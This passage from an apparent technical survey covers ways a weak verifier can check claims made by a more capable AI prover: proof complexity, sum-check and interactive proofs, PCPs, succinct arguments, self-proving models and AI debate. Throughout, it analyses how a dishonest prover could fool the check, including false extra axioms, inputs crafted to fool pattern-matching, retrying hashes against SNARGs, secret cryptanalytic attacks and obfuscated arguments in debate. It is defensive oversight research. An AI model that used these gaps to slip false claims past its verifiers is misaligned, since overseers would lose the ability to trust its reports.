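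Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later gave a short argument for this kind of speed-up. Let T be a standard theory of arithmetic and A a statement that T cannot prove. Suppose a computable function f limited the saving, so that any theorem of T with a k-symbol proof from T plus A had a proof of at most f(k) symbols from T alone. For any statement B, "A or B" has a very short proof once A is an axiom. So if T alone proves "A or B", it has a proof within a length that a computer can calculate in advance, and the computer could decide whether T proves "A or B" by checking every string up to that length.

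But T proves "A or B" exactly when B follows from T plus "not A", so the computer could decide, for every B, whether B follows from T plus "not A". That theory includes arithmetic, and it is consistent because T doesn't prove A. No algorithm can decide what follows from a consistent theory that includes arithmetic, so no such f exists.

Krajíček points out that speed-up results like this depend on undecidability and give no insight into the lengths of propositional proofs. They still matter for oversight, because a prover may ask the verifier to accept one more axiom. That axiom may shorten proofs enormously, but if it is false, it also gives short proofs of false claims, and every step of those proofs passes the check.

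### Finding a short proof that exists

Even when a short proof exists, a prover may be unable to find it. Cook and Reckhow noted that if P = NP, an algorithm can decide in polynomially many steps whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols in standard set theory. Atserias and Müller (2019) showed in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* that if P differs from NP, finding short proofs is infeasible in the worst case even for resolution.

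They proved that resolution is not automatable unless P = NP. A proof system is automatable if some program can find a refutation of any unsatisfiable formula in time polynomial in the size of the formula and the length of its shortest refutation. The time limit depends on that length because no program can quickly write down a refutation when every refutation is long.

The argument concerns refutations of formulas that themselves describe refutations. From any 3-SAT formula F, one can build a formula G whose clauses roughly describe a resolution refutation of F with a certain length. There are two cases.

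- If some choice of values satisfies F, no refutation of F exists, and there is a short refutation of G. Every line of a supposed refutation of F must be true under the satisfying values, so one can go through the lines in order and find a true part in each. The last line is the empty clause, which has none.
- If nothing satisfies F, any refutation of G is extremely long, with more than 2^(r^(1/d)) lines, where r is the size of G and d can be close to 2.

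A program that always found refutations not much longer than the shortest could therefore solve 3-SAT. If it produced a refutation of G within a polynomial amount of time, F would be satisfiable, and if it didn't, F would be unsatisfiable. Most of the paper deals with the second case, which required a harder version of the formula than the obvious one.

An earlier theorem about automating resolution assumed ETH, so it would lose its support if the refutation of ETH holds up. Atserias and Müller's result assumes only P ≠ NP. Stronger rules, such as those of Frege systems, can make proofs much shorter without making them easy to find. The evidence that short Frege proofs are hard to find comes from cryptography. Maria Luisa Bonet and colleagues showed that an efficient search for near-shortest Frege proofs would break the Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a widely used method for agreeing on secret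 keys.

Even a completely honest AI system may correctly believe that a conclusion follows but be unable to produce a proof, even when one of a few pages exists. A missing proof therefore gives the verifier only weak evidence that the conclusion is false.

### A proof of 200 terabytes

One famous machine-checked proof in propositional logic concerns Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c². The question is whether one can divide the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on into two parts so that neither contains such a triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for those up to 7,825.

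Each number gets a variable that records which part it is in. Each triple gets two clauses, one that rules out all three numbers being in the first part and one that rules out all three being in the second. For the numbers up to 7,825, this gives 18,944 clauses. A program simplified the formula and split the problem into a million cases. A solver then worked through each case by trying values until it reached a contradiction. Each time, it recorded a new clause that ruled out the failed combination and tried again. The recorded clauses make up the proof.

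The proof format permits some steps that resolution does not. For example, the solver could assume that the number 2,520 is in the first part. This doesn't follow from the clauses, but the two parts are interchangeable, so if any solution exists, there is one with 2,520 in the first part. A proof in this format can be converted to a proof in resolution with abbreviations, or the reverse, with at most a polynomial increase in length.

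A computer can check a valid division of the first 7,824 numbers in about a second, but the proof that no division works for the first 7,825 took up almost 200 terabytes. A person reading a thousand symbols a minute would need about 380,000 years to read it. Heule and colleagues therefore published a 68-gigabyte description of how the proof splits into cases, from which anyone with enough computing power can regenerate the proof.

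Checking the proof took about 16,000 hours of processor time, nearly half of the roughly 35,000 hours it took to find. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check by a formally verified program. Regenerating the solver's proof took 508 processor days, converting it to a more detailed format took 871, and checking all the cases took 2,608. The checker never needed more than 67 megabytes of memory, much less than the solver, so a verifier with little memory could run it. But it did about five times as much computation as the solver.

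People can check one small part of the reasoning by hand, the last step. In every valid division of the first 7,824 numbers, 5,180 and 5,865 are in one part and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Since 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², 7,825 cannot go in either part. But the claim that those four numbers always divide this way comes from the machine's search, which Heule and colleagues describe as, to a human, "a giant heap of random information". Nobody knows whether a human-readable proof exists.

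The result also depends on the clauses being a correct translation of the question. A person can inspect the 19-line program that generated them, but has to trust the checker for the 200-terabyte proof.

### What an AI system can hand over

These theorems give lower bounds on proof length only for the hardest formulas of a given size, or for one family such as the pigeonhole clauses. The claims people want checked may be much easier and have short proofs. Solvers routinely settle large formulas from hardware design, which they could not do if every formula were as hard as the worst.

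There is also a more general reason to hope for short proofs. A prover has usually reached its conclusion itself, rather than being given a true statement chosen by an adversary. If it did so by sound steps, the record of those steps is a proof. An accurate record is no longer than the work the prover did, apart from the bookkeeping needed to write each step down. Cook and Reckhow's theorem relies on the same idea, since its argument uses the coded record of a computation that accepts a statement as the proof of that statement.

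Often the prover can hand over much less than the full record. If it tried a thousand approaches and one worked, the verifier needs only that one. But to prove that no case works, the prover may have to rule out every case and can leave out very little. The Pythagorean triples proof is of this kind, and checking it took work comparable to finding it. A verifier given an honest record can therefore check a proof without being clever, though it may still need to be fast.

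The verifier must also accept the kind of step that the record contains. A system that can count can quickly prove that 101 pigeons don't fit in 100 holes, one to a hole. If the verifier accepts only resolution, the system has no short proof to give it, even though its reasoning was sound. If the record is a run of a special algorithm, it supports the conclusion only if the algorithm is correct, which requires its own proof. The verifier has to check that proof only once for all runs.

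In 1979, the best upper bound Cook and Reckhow knew for proof length was exponential in every proof system. Recent algorithms appear to refute the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), and the records of their runs would serve as proofs of unsatisfiability of subexponential length. Brunner and colleagues report that these algorithms handle clauses of any size, taking 2^O(L/√(log L)) steps on a list of clauses with total length L.

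Some formulas have no proofs that short in resolution. In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that random formulas with a fixed, sufficiently high ratio of clauses to variables almost always require resolution refutations of exponential length. The clauses of a random formula connect its variables in a dense network that doesn't split into separate parts. Dias and Lima identify this property, called expansion, as the common source of lower bounds for resolution. For large enough random formulas, the record of a new algorithm's run would be shorter than any resolution refutation, so translating it into resolution steps would make it longer.

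An AI system that reached its conclusion by recognizing a pattern or guessing may have no record showing that the conclusion follows from the premises. One could in principle write down every multiplication and addition a language model performed to produce its answer. Checking that record would establish that the model produced the answer, but not that the answer follows from the premises, because the steps are arithmetic on numbers learned in training, and nobody has shown that this arithmetic leads only to valid conclusions.

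Random formulas show how reliable such a system can be without having a proof. A formula with 1,000 variables and 10,000 random clauses of three variables each is almost certainly unsatisfiable. Any particular choice of values satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so it satisfies all of them with probability (7/8)^10,000. There are 2^1,000 choices, so the expected number of satisfying choices is about 2^−926. A system could learn to answer "unsatisfiable" whenever a formula has ten clauses per variable, and it would almost never be wrong on formulas drawn this way. Yet nobody knows how to produce short proofs for such formulas in general, in resolution or in any other proof system.

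Someone could fool the system by choosing the variables' values first and then picking only clauses that those values satisfy. The resulting formula would have the same ratio of clauses to variables, and the system would wrongly answer "unsatisfiable". A verifier that relied on the system's record would accept this wrong answer. Requiring proofs would prevent that, but it would leave nearly all the genuine cases undecided, even though the system answered them correctly.

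## Can questions and random spot checks replace reading a proof?

Random sampling saves almost no work on an ordinary proof. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, reading 30 random steps finds it 3% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it requires reading 950. Sampling works far better if the prover restates the claim in terms of polynomials, because two different polynomials of low degree disagree at almost every point. A single false step then causes disagreement nearly everywhere, and a few random checks will probably expose it.

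One approach is to question the prover. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. The verifier works in polynomial time and chooses its questions at random, while the prover may have unlimited computing power. The protocol must be complete, and sound except for a small probability of error. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes interactive proofs as a probabilistic counterpart of NP. The randomness is essential because if the prover could predict every question, it could write out all its answers in advance, and the verifier would be checking an ordinary short proof.

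### The sum-check protocol

In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published the protocol now called sum-check, which much of the later work builds on. It lets a verifier check the sum of a polynomial's values at exponentially many points while evaluating the polynomial at only one point.

For example, a prover might claim that the values of g(x, y, z) = 2x³ + xz + yz at the eight inputs made up of 0s and 1s add up to 12. A verifier could easily add eight values, but with 100 variables there would be 2^100 of them. Both parties do their arithmetic modulo a prime, here 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

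The prover first sums g over y and z, leaving x as a variable. The four terms are 2x³, 2x³ + x, 2x³ and 2x³ + x + 1, so the prover sends 8x³ + 2x + 1. The verifier checks that the degree is at most 3 and that the values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 11, add up to 12.

Many wrong polynomials would pass that test, so the verifier also picks a random number, say 2, and calculates that the prover's polynomial equals 69 there. If the polynomial was right, the four values of g(2, y, z) must add up to 69. The prover and verifier then check this smaller claim in the same way, eliminating y and then z.

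| Variable | Prover sends | Verifier adds the values at 0 and 1 | Random point | Next claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 8x³ + 2x + 1 | 1 + 11 = 12 | x = 2 | 69 |
| y | y + 34 | 34 + 35 = 69 | y = 4 | 38 |
| z | 6z + 16 | 16 + 22 = 38 | z = 5 | 46 |

The last claim is that g(2, 4, 5) equals 46. The verifier calculates 16 + 10 + 20 = 46 and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 13. The correct first polynomial would fail the test, so the prover has to send a wrong one, such as 8x³ + 3x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 12. At x = 2 it equals 71, but the true sum is 69, so the prover has to defend another false claim. It can send y + 35, which passes but gives 39 at y = 4 instead of 38. It can then send 7z + 16, which passes but gives 51 at z = 5. The verifier calculates that the true value is 46 and rejects the claim.

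The prover escapes detection only if its false polynomial agrees with the true one at a randomly chosen point. It can then answer honestly from that point on. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points, and two of degree 1 at no more than one, so the chance of escape is at most (3 + 1 + 1)/101, or about 5%. With the prime 2^61 − 1 instead of 101, the bound is about 2 in 10^18. The prime must also be larger than any total the sum could reach, because 12 and 113 are the same number modulo 101.

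### Checking that a formula has no solution

Sum-check applies to logic because formulas can be written as polynomials. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The polynomial then equals 1 for every choice of true/false values that satisfies the formula and 0 for every other choice. Its sum over all 0/1 inputs is the number of satisfying choices, so the formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the sum is 0.

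The four clauses about Ann and Bob's meeting give a product of four such expressions. The prover claims that this product sums to 0 and sends 2x(1 − x), which is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1. If the verifier picks x = 2, this polynomial equals −4. If the verifier then picks y = 3, the four clauses take the values −1, 4, 5 and −5. Their product is 100, which the prover's last polynomial must match at y = 3. The values 2 and 3 don't represent whether someone attends the meeting, but checking the polynomials at such values lets the verifier catch a dishonest prover.

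The protocol also works for formulas with no known short proof, such as the random formula with 1,000 variables and 10,000 clauses discussed earlier. The exchange for that formula would take 1,000 rounds and about four megabytes, and a false claim would survive with probability at most 30,000/2^1,000. But the honest prover has to compute sums with up to 2^999 terms each. A system that had only learned to recognize such formulas by their ratio of clauses to variables could not answer the verifier's first question.

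### IP = PSPACE

IP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs. Since unsatisfiability is coNP-complete, sum-check shows that all of coNP is in IP. Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE by extending the method to quantified Boolean formulas.

In Shamir's proof, "for every x" becomes the product of the polynomial's values at x = 0 and x = 1, and "there is an x" combines the two values by the rule for "or". Each quantifier can double the degree of the remaining variables, so after 50 quantifiers the polynomials would be too long to send. In a version of Shamir's solution simplified by others, extra rounds replace powers such as x² and x³ with x. This keeps the polynomial's values the same at 0 and 1, where all positive powers of x equal x.

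The theorem also limits what questioning can achieve, because every problem with an interactive proof is in PSPACE. A computer with polynomial memory can work through every possible exchange, one branch at a time, and calculate the best chance any prover has of convincing the verifier.

A weak verifier can use questions and random checks to test claims whose written evidence is too long to read. The written evidence for a quantified formula with 100 alternating variables may be a strategy with 2^50 entries, but in the simplified protocol the verifier can check the claim in about 5,000 rounds of short messages. If NP differs from PSPACE, as most researchers believe, some claims of this kind have no short proof in any written system.

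The verifier needs no secrets, because it can announce each random number as soon as it has received the prover's polynomial. *State of the Art Report*, a 2023 survey of verified computation, calls such protocols public-coin. The verifier must not announce a number any earlier, because a prover that knew the random points in advance could choose false polynomials that agree with the true ones at those points. A transcript therefore doesn't convince a third party, who cannot tell whether each number was chosen at random after the prover sent its polynomial.

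*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. People make arithmetic mistakes and are poor at choosing random numbers, so in practice a person would leave the questioning to a small program and trust it. *iSMC* (2026) presents a working tool of this kind, which checks system designs and certifies its results through an interactive protocol.

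### Probabilistically checkable proofs

In a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, the prover writes out a long document once, and the verifier reads a few randomly chosen places instead of asking questions. The document encodes an ordinary proof so that any error in the proof affects almost every place in the document.

Suppose a prover has a list of 1,000 numbers and claims that each is the square of the one before it, modulo the prime 1,000,003. Some polynomial P of degree at most 999 gives the first number at x = 1, the second at x = 2, and so on. The prover writes a table of P's values at all 1,000,003 possible points. Changing one number in the list produces a different polynomial, which agrees with P at no more than 999 points, so over 99.9% of the table changes.

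The verifier also has to test the rule. If every step is correct, P(x + 1) − P(x)² is zero at x = 1, 2, ..., 999. It is then a multiple of Z(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)...(x − 999), and the prover supplies a second table with the values of the quotient, H. The verifier picks a random x, reads P(x), P(x + 1) and H(x), and checks that

P(x + 1) − P(x)² = Z(x)H(x).

If even one of the 999 steps is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials of degree at most 1,998, so they agree at no more than 1,998 points. With three reads, a verifier catches the error with probability 99.8%, whereas three random reads of the original list would almost always miss it.

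This calculation assumes that the tables contain the values of polynomials of the stated degrees, but a dishonest prover can write anything in them. Checking this assumption directly would take more than 1,000 reads. Full constructions use additional tables or polynomials in several variables, which let the verifier test the degree with far fewer reads.

The PCP theorem, which Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others proved in 1992, applies to every claim in NP. Each true claim has a proof of polynomial length that the verifier can check by reading a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. A false claim passes with probability at most one half, so 20 independent repetitions reduce that probability to about one in a million.

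The verifier still has to read the claim, and the prover has to write the encoded proof, which is longer than the original. Encoding the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples would spare the verifier nearly all the reading, but the prover would have to write more than 200 terabytes. If a claim has only long ordinary proofs, its probabilistically checkable proofs are long too.

### Provers with limited computing power

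An honest prover in Shamir's protocol may need exponential time, which is infeasible for any AI system. In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed interactive proofs for computations the prover can feasibly carry out, which let the verifier confirm the result without repeating the work. Researchers call these proofs doubly efficient because the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier is much faster.

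The protocol treats the computation as a layered circuit, in which each gate combines two values from the layer below. The verifier starts with the claimed output. One run of sum-check turns a claim about a layer into a claim about the value, at a random point, of the polynomial that encodes the layer below. After the last layer, only a claim about the input remains, which the verifier can check without the prover's help.

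The number of rounds depends mainly on the number of layers. A circuit with a billion gates in 100 equal layers would need around 5,000 short rounds. The verifier saves the most work when the circuit has few layers and regular wiring, because regular wiring means it doesn't have to read a description of every gate. In 2016 Omer Reingold and two colleagues gave constant-round protocols for polynomial-time computations that use little memory.

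These proofs add relatively little to the prover's running time. According to *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014), the 2008 protocol may multiply that time by a logarithmic factor, and a later version by Justin Thaler may multiply it by only a constant.

### Succinct arguments and their assumptions

Joe Kilian showed in 1992 how a prover can use a probabilistically checkable proof without sending the whole proof. The prover needs a hash function that turns any data into a short fingerprint and makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. It hashes the entries of the proof in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint remains, which it sends to the verifier. The verifier then picks which entries to read. For each one, the prover reveals the entry and the fingerprints that connect it to the final fingerprint.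 In a proof with a billion entries, that takes about 30 fingerprints, or one kilobyte, per entry read. The prover can't change an entry after the verifier picks it unless the prover finds two inputs with the same fingerprint.

Silvio Micali removed the interaction by having the prover derive the verifier's questions from the hash, which leaves a single short message that anyone can check later. Cryptographers call this a succinct non-interactive argument, or SNARG, and blockchains use them widely. However, a dishonest prover can try again in private until the hash produces convenient questions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) compares a SNARG designed so that cheating takes about 2^128 attempts with an interactive version, where a chance of about 2^−40 of accepting a false proof is low enough because the prover gets only one attempt.

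An argument gives a weaker guarantee than a proof because it is sound only against provers limited to polynomial time, while a proof is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power (*VRMaaS*, 2026). *VRMaaS* applies these tools to a service that runs a reward model, the model that scores answers during training. A customer could confirm that a particular model produced a score, but not that the answer deserved that score.

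Guan and colleagues doubt that it is prudent to rely on unproven cryptographic assumptions to oversee AI. They cite the claimed refutations of ETH and a preprint that builds on them, released on 28 October 2026 by researchers in Bochum, Germany. The preprint concerns the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. Many digital signatures and some succinct arguments are secure only if this problem is hard. According to Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, the new algorithm takes expected time 2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)) for numbers of b bits, whereas the best general methods had needed exponential time.

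The result had not been peer reviewed, and the preprint did not estimate how many operations it would take to break P-256, a common 256-bit curve that older methods break in about 2^128 operations. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithm natural, the formula would give about 2^167 operations, more than the older methods need. As with 3-SAT, a method that is faster in theory may make no difference at practical sizes.

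The lattice results that Anthropic published a month later are also far from a practical attack. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that the cryptographer Christopher Peikert thinks Anthropic had found no improved attack on the adopted standards, and that "unstructured" lattice designs looked more secure as a result. On 2 December the US National Security Agency nevertheless urged agencies to upgrade their systems, citing discoveries by AI companies. In a joint statement quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA and two other government bodies said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

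Neither the elliptic-curve preprint nor the lattice papers attack the hash functions that Kilian's method needs, so they give little reason to distrust hash-based arguments today. Computational soundness is still a problem for oversight, though, because the verifier has to assume that a system more capable than itself cannot solve certain problems. If the prover has found an attack that no human cryptographer knows, it can produce convincing arguments for false claims. Sum-check and the interactive proofs built on it don't have this weakness, because their error bounds hold for every possible prover.

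### Models trained to prove their own answers

A language model may give the right answer without being able to prove it. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a model to do both. For each task, a person writes a verifier program and proves that it is sound. The model gives an answer and then replies to the verifier's questions, and the verifier accepts or rejects the answer.

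For every input and every possible prover, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. The model's success rate is only an average over inputs. A model is β-self-proving if it convinces the verifier with probability at least β on inputs drawn from a given distribution. Such a model is therefore right at least β − s of the time on that distribution. If β is 0.96 and s is 0.01, it is right at least 95% of the time.

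A user who knows only that a model is 95% accurate can't tell which answers are wrong. With a sound verifier, the user can check each answer individually. If the inputs change and the model does worse, the verifier will reject more often, but it won't become easier to fool.

One of the two training methods Amit and colleagues describe is transcript learning, in which the model learns to reproduce the prover's side of exchanges that the verifier accepted. This requires a supply of such exchanges, which can be easier to construct backwards. For example, factoring p − 1 for a large prime p is generally hard, but one can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1, and keep the result if it is prime.

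The other method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback (RLVF), needs no examples. The model generates its own answers and replies, and training reinforces them only when the verifier accepts. A model that never succeeds would learn nothing, so transcript learning can be used first to get it started. Amit and colleagues prove that transcript learning converges to a self-proving model, but their proof relies on simplifying assumptions that may not hold for real networks, including a form of convexity.

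One test of the idea used the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The prover supports its answer with two integers. For example, to show that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, it gives −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30 and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide that sum, so none can be larger than 6.

Papernotes' *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* reports that the best version, whose training transcripts also included intermediate steps of the calculation, succeeded at answering and convincing the verifier 96% of the time. A small network can therefore learn to produce proofs along with answers. But this is a very easy case, because a simple program can find the greatest common divisor and the multipliers without a model.

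RLVF resembles reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which AI developers now use widely. Amit and colleagues regard RLVR as an implementation of their algorithm with one added term that keeps the model close to its starting point. RLVR's success is good evidence that feedback from a checking program can train large models, but it is weaker evidence for self-proving models because many RLVR checkers compare an answer with a stored solution. Such checkers work during training but can't confirm the answer to a new question.

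In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) train the verifier as well as the prover, and contrast this with self-proving models, which require a hand-written verifier. A learned verifier can handle tasks for which nobody knows how to write a checking program, but unless it is proven sound, a prover may find inputs that fool it.

### Steps that cannot be written out

Sum-check and the methods built on it require the whole computation in explicit form, because the parties have to rewrite it as polynomials. They cannot do this for oracle steps, such as human judgments or database lookups. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a long legal contract in which human judgment determines whether each passage is correct.

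Suppose an oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no to questions described by two bits. Its answers to the questions (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are a, b, c and d. At the random point (2, 4), the simplest polynomial that matches these answers equals 3a − 4b − 6c + 8d. The verifier needs this value for the last step of sum-check, and the value depends on all four answers. With 100-bit questions, it would depend on 2^100 answers.

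The oracle can't help, because it only answers questions whose bits are 0 or 1. A person who can judge whether a summary is fair, for example, has no answer to a question whose bits are 2 and 4. If an oracle could answer such questions, the method would work again. Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed in 2009 that IP = PSPACE still holds when the verifier can also query a low-degree polynomial that extends the oracle.

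A theorem or protocol relativizes if it still holds when every party, including any cheating prover, can query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. For example, the fact that every question in P is also in NP relativizes, because the verifier can ignore the prover and run the computation itself, querying the oracle whenever the computation does.

IP = PSPACE does not relativize. For example, suppose a prover claims that an oracle answers "no" to all 2^100 possible 100-bit questions. A computer with little memory could check this by trying the questions one at a time. Suppose a weak verifier could also check it by talking to the prover and asking the oracle at most a million questions. When the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier, but there is some question that the verifier asks with probability below 1 in 10^24. If the oracle's answer to that question is changed to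 "yes", the claim becomes false. A cheating prover can then send the same messages as the honest one, and the verifier will almost certainly accept the false claim.

In 1988 Fortnow and Michael Sipser showed that some coNP claims have no interactive proofs when computations can consult a certain oracle. Two years later, Fortnow and three colleagues published sum-check, which provides interactive proofs for all of coNP when there is no oracle. Guan and colleagues cite results that rule out efficient checking of arbitrary oracle computations, even with cryptography that assumes cheating provers have limited computing power.

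Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall, writing for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, conclude that "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". This seems too strong for claims of pure logic or claims about fully specified programs, which involve no oracle. A neural network with known weights is not a black-box oracle either, since one can write out its arithmetic, though at great length. The conclusion is much more convincing for tasks that depend on what people would say about a contract or a summary.

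The impossibility argument works because nobody tells the verifier which answer changed. A second prover could point out the question whose answer changed, and the verifier could confirm this with one query. This is the idea behind debate. Single-prover protocols have to restrict the computation instead, for example by requiring that its result stay the same if a few answers change.

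## Can two competing systems expose a faulty inference?

Debate adds a second prover that gains by exposing the first one's errors. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. Two systems state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the system that gave the most true, useful information, and the other loses. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

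A complete case for an answer would cover every objection, every reply to each objection, and so on. These form a tree far too large to read, but a debate follows only one path through it. Similarly, an amateur Go player cannot tell whether a professional's move was good, but can watch two professionals play on from it and count the final score. The score is evidence about the move because both players looked for the best continuation, so the alternatives they passed over were probably no better for them.

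### Ten rounds for 1,024 steps

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a prime-counting example. In a small version, the prover claims that there are 173 primes from 0 to 1,023, when there are 172. The claim depends on whether each of the 1,024 numbers is prime, and the judge will check only one of them.

The prover must first say how many primes each half of the range contains. The two counts have to add up to the incorrect total of 173, so at least one is wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, the prover splits that half in the same way, and they continue until one number is left.

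| Round | Range in dispute | Prover's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 to 1,023 | 173 | 172 |
| 1 | 512 to 1,023 | 76 | 75 |
| 2 | 768 to 1,023 | 38 | 37 |
| 3 | 896 to 1,023 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 960 to 1,023 | 11 | 10 |
| 5 | 992 to 1,023 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 992 to 1,007 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 1,000 to 1,007 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1,000 to 1,003 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1,000 to 1,001 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,001 | 1 | 0 |

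The prover must now claim that 1,001 is prime. The judge divides it by 7, gets 143, and rejects the original claim after ten additions and one division. A random check of one number would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking 1,001. If the prover had put the extra prime elsewhere, the opponent would have traced it there. If the prover had claimed 172 and counted correctly throughout, the count for every half would have been correct, and the opponent would have lost whichever halves it chose.

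Doubling the number of steps adds only one round, so 60 rounds are enough for a billion billion steps. The method relies on a false claim always having a false half, which the addition guarantees. It also relies on the opponent to identify that half, which depends on the opponent's ability.

The same narrowing could work on a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. The opponent names the first mistake, and so accepts every earlier step and can't switch to a new objection each time one fails. The debaters then narrow the dispute to a single inference, which the judge may be able to check without understanding its terms. For example, suppose both sides accept that a certain "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. A judge who has never studied category theory can still see that the free functor is unique. Irving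 and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, since people may be poor at checking sentences full of unfamiliar words, and a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical.

### Why perfect play reaches PSPACE

If the prover makes one statement and the judge checks it, the question is whether there is a statement x that the judge accepts. That is an NP question. If the opponent may reply, the question becomes whether there is an x that the judge accepts for every reply y. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every".

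With polynomially many rounds, debate is the game on quantified formulas described earlier, with the judge substituting the final values. Whichever side is right about the formula has a winning strategy, so perfect play always produces the right verdict. Because deciding such formulas is PSPACE-complete, debate before a polynomial-time judge can settle every question in PSPACE but, like interactive proofs, none beyond it. The result is older than AI debate. Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer studied the same kind of contest under another name in 1981.

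Unlike Shamir's protocol for a single prover, debate relativizes, so it still works when some steps are human judgments. In a long computation that consults people along the way, the prover states what the computer's memory holds at the midpoint, and the opponent says whether the error lies before or after it. They repeat this on the half with the alleged error until they disagree about a single step. The judge recalculates that step if it is an ordinary one and asks a person if it is a human judgment. Nobody has to express the judgment as a formula or know the person's reasons for it.

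However, perfect play may require exponential computing time. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and base their practical case on a claim they regard as empirical, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

### Debate between provers with limited time

In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn that claim into a theorem for one class of problems. Suppose a computer can settle a yes-or-no question in T steps, some of which put questions of length l to human judgment. Then there is a debate protocol with these costs:

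- Each honest prover needs O(T log T) time, little more than it takes to answer the question.
- The verifier needs O(l log T) time.
- The verifier asks for O(1) human judgments, a fixed number that does not grow with T.

The side with the correct answer always wins, even against an adversary with unlimited computing power.

The prover writes a transcript of the whole computation. The opponent names one step it claims is wrong and the earlier entries that step uses, and the verifier checks only that step. An honest opponent can find an error without a search, by redoing the computation and comparing the results with the transcript. The verifier needs a way to look up parts of the transcript without reading it all. It can also question separate copies of the prover and the opponent that cannot communicate, so a dishonest system cannot fit its answers to the disputed step. With a language model,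 questioning a separate copy only requires asking the same model again with the earlier messages removed.

Without this cross-examination, the verifier's time rises to O(S log T), where S is the memory the computation uses. If the prover proposes a solution and a proof, and checking them takes T steps, the honest side needs only O(T) time. In a debate about a contract, people would then need to read only one disputed passage, however long the contract is.

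The protocol needs more human judgments when it allows for differences between people's answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. The prover estimates that 75% of people would say a certain study has a clear flaw, and excludes it. If the opponent objects, the verifier asks a sample of people, and the prover wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. The number of judgments is now O(K²), where K measures how strongly small changes in people's answers affect the result. K is small when the result is an average over many answers, but very large when it depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, because changing a single answer reverses it. The honest side also no longer wins every time. A true claim passes with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5, so the verifier has to repeat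 the debate and take the majority.

The theorem shows that the number of judgments required stays fixed as tasks grow, but not that this number is practical. With K equal to 1, the sample size in the published protocol is about 20 million answers about the single disputed step. Other constants would lower this, and the machine-checked version of the theorem uses different ones. But the verifier has to detect discrepancies of 1/600, and even with 90,000 answers, the typical error in an estimated share near one half is still that large.

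All these results assume that the prover can produce a transcript of polynomial length that people could, given enough time, read in full and judge correct. The theorems also assume that both provers can predict human judgments accurately and that those judgments are worth following. If every step is formal, a small program can check the transcript without an opponent, and debate saves only computing time. Doubly-efficient debate is most useful for long arguments in which some steps need human judgment.

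### Obfuscated arguments

Writing everything out gives up the main attraction of the original proposal, in which debaters explore a tree too large to write down. But exploring such a tree is difficult when debaters have limited computing power, because a dishonest debater can build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem in *Debate update* (2020).

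A simple case uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime but doesn't reveal a factor, and no known algorithm for ordinary computers finds factors of such numbers in polynomial time. A dishonest prover claims that the number is prime because nothing from 2 up to its square root divides it, and splits that range in half. The test result implies that one half contains a divisor, but the opponent would have to factor the number to identify the correct half in every round.

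In the halving argument, a false claim still has a false half, but the opponent can only guess which half it is. With about 1,024 rounds to go, its chance of arriving at the divisor is around 1 in 2^1,024. The PSPACE theorem remains true because an opponent with unlimited computing power could factor the number.

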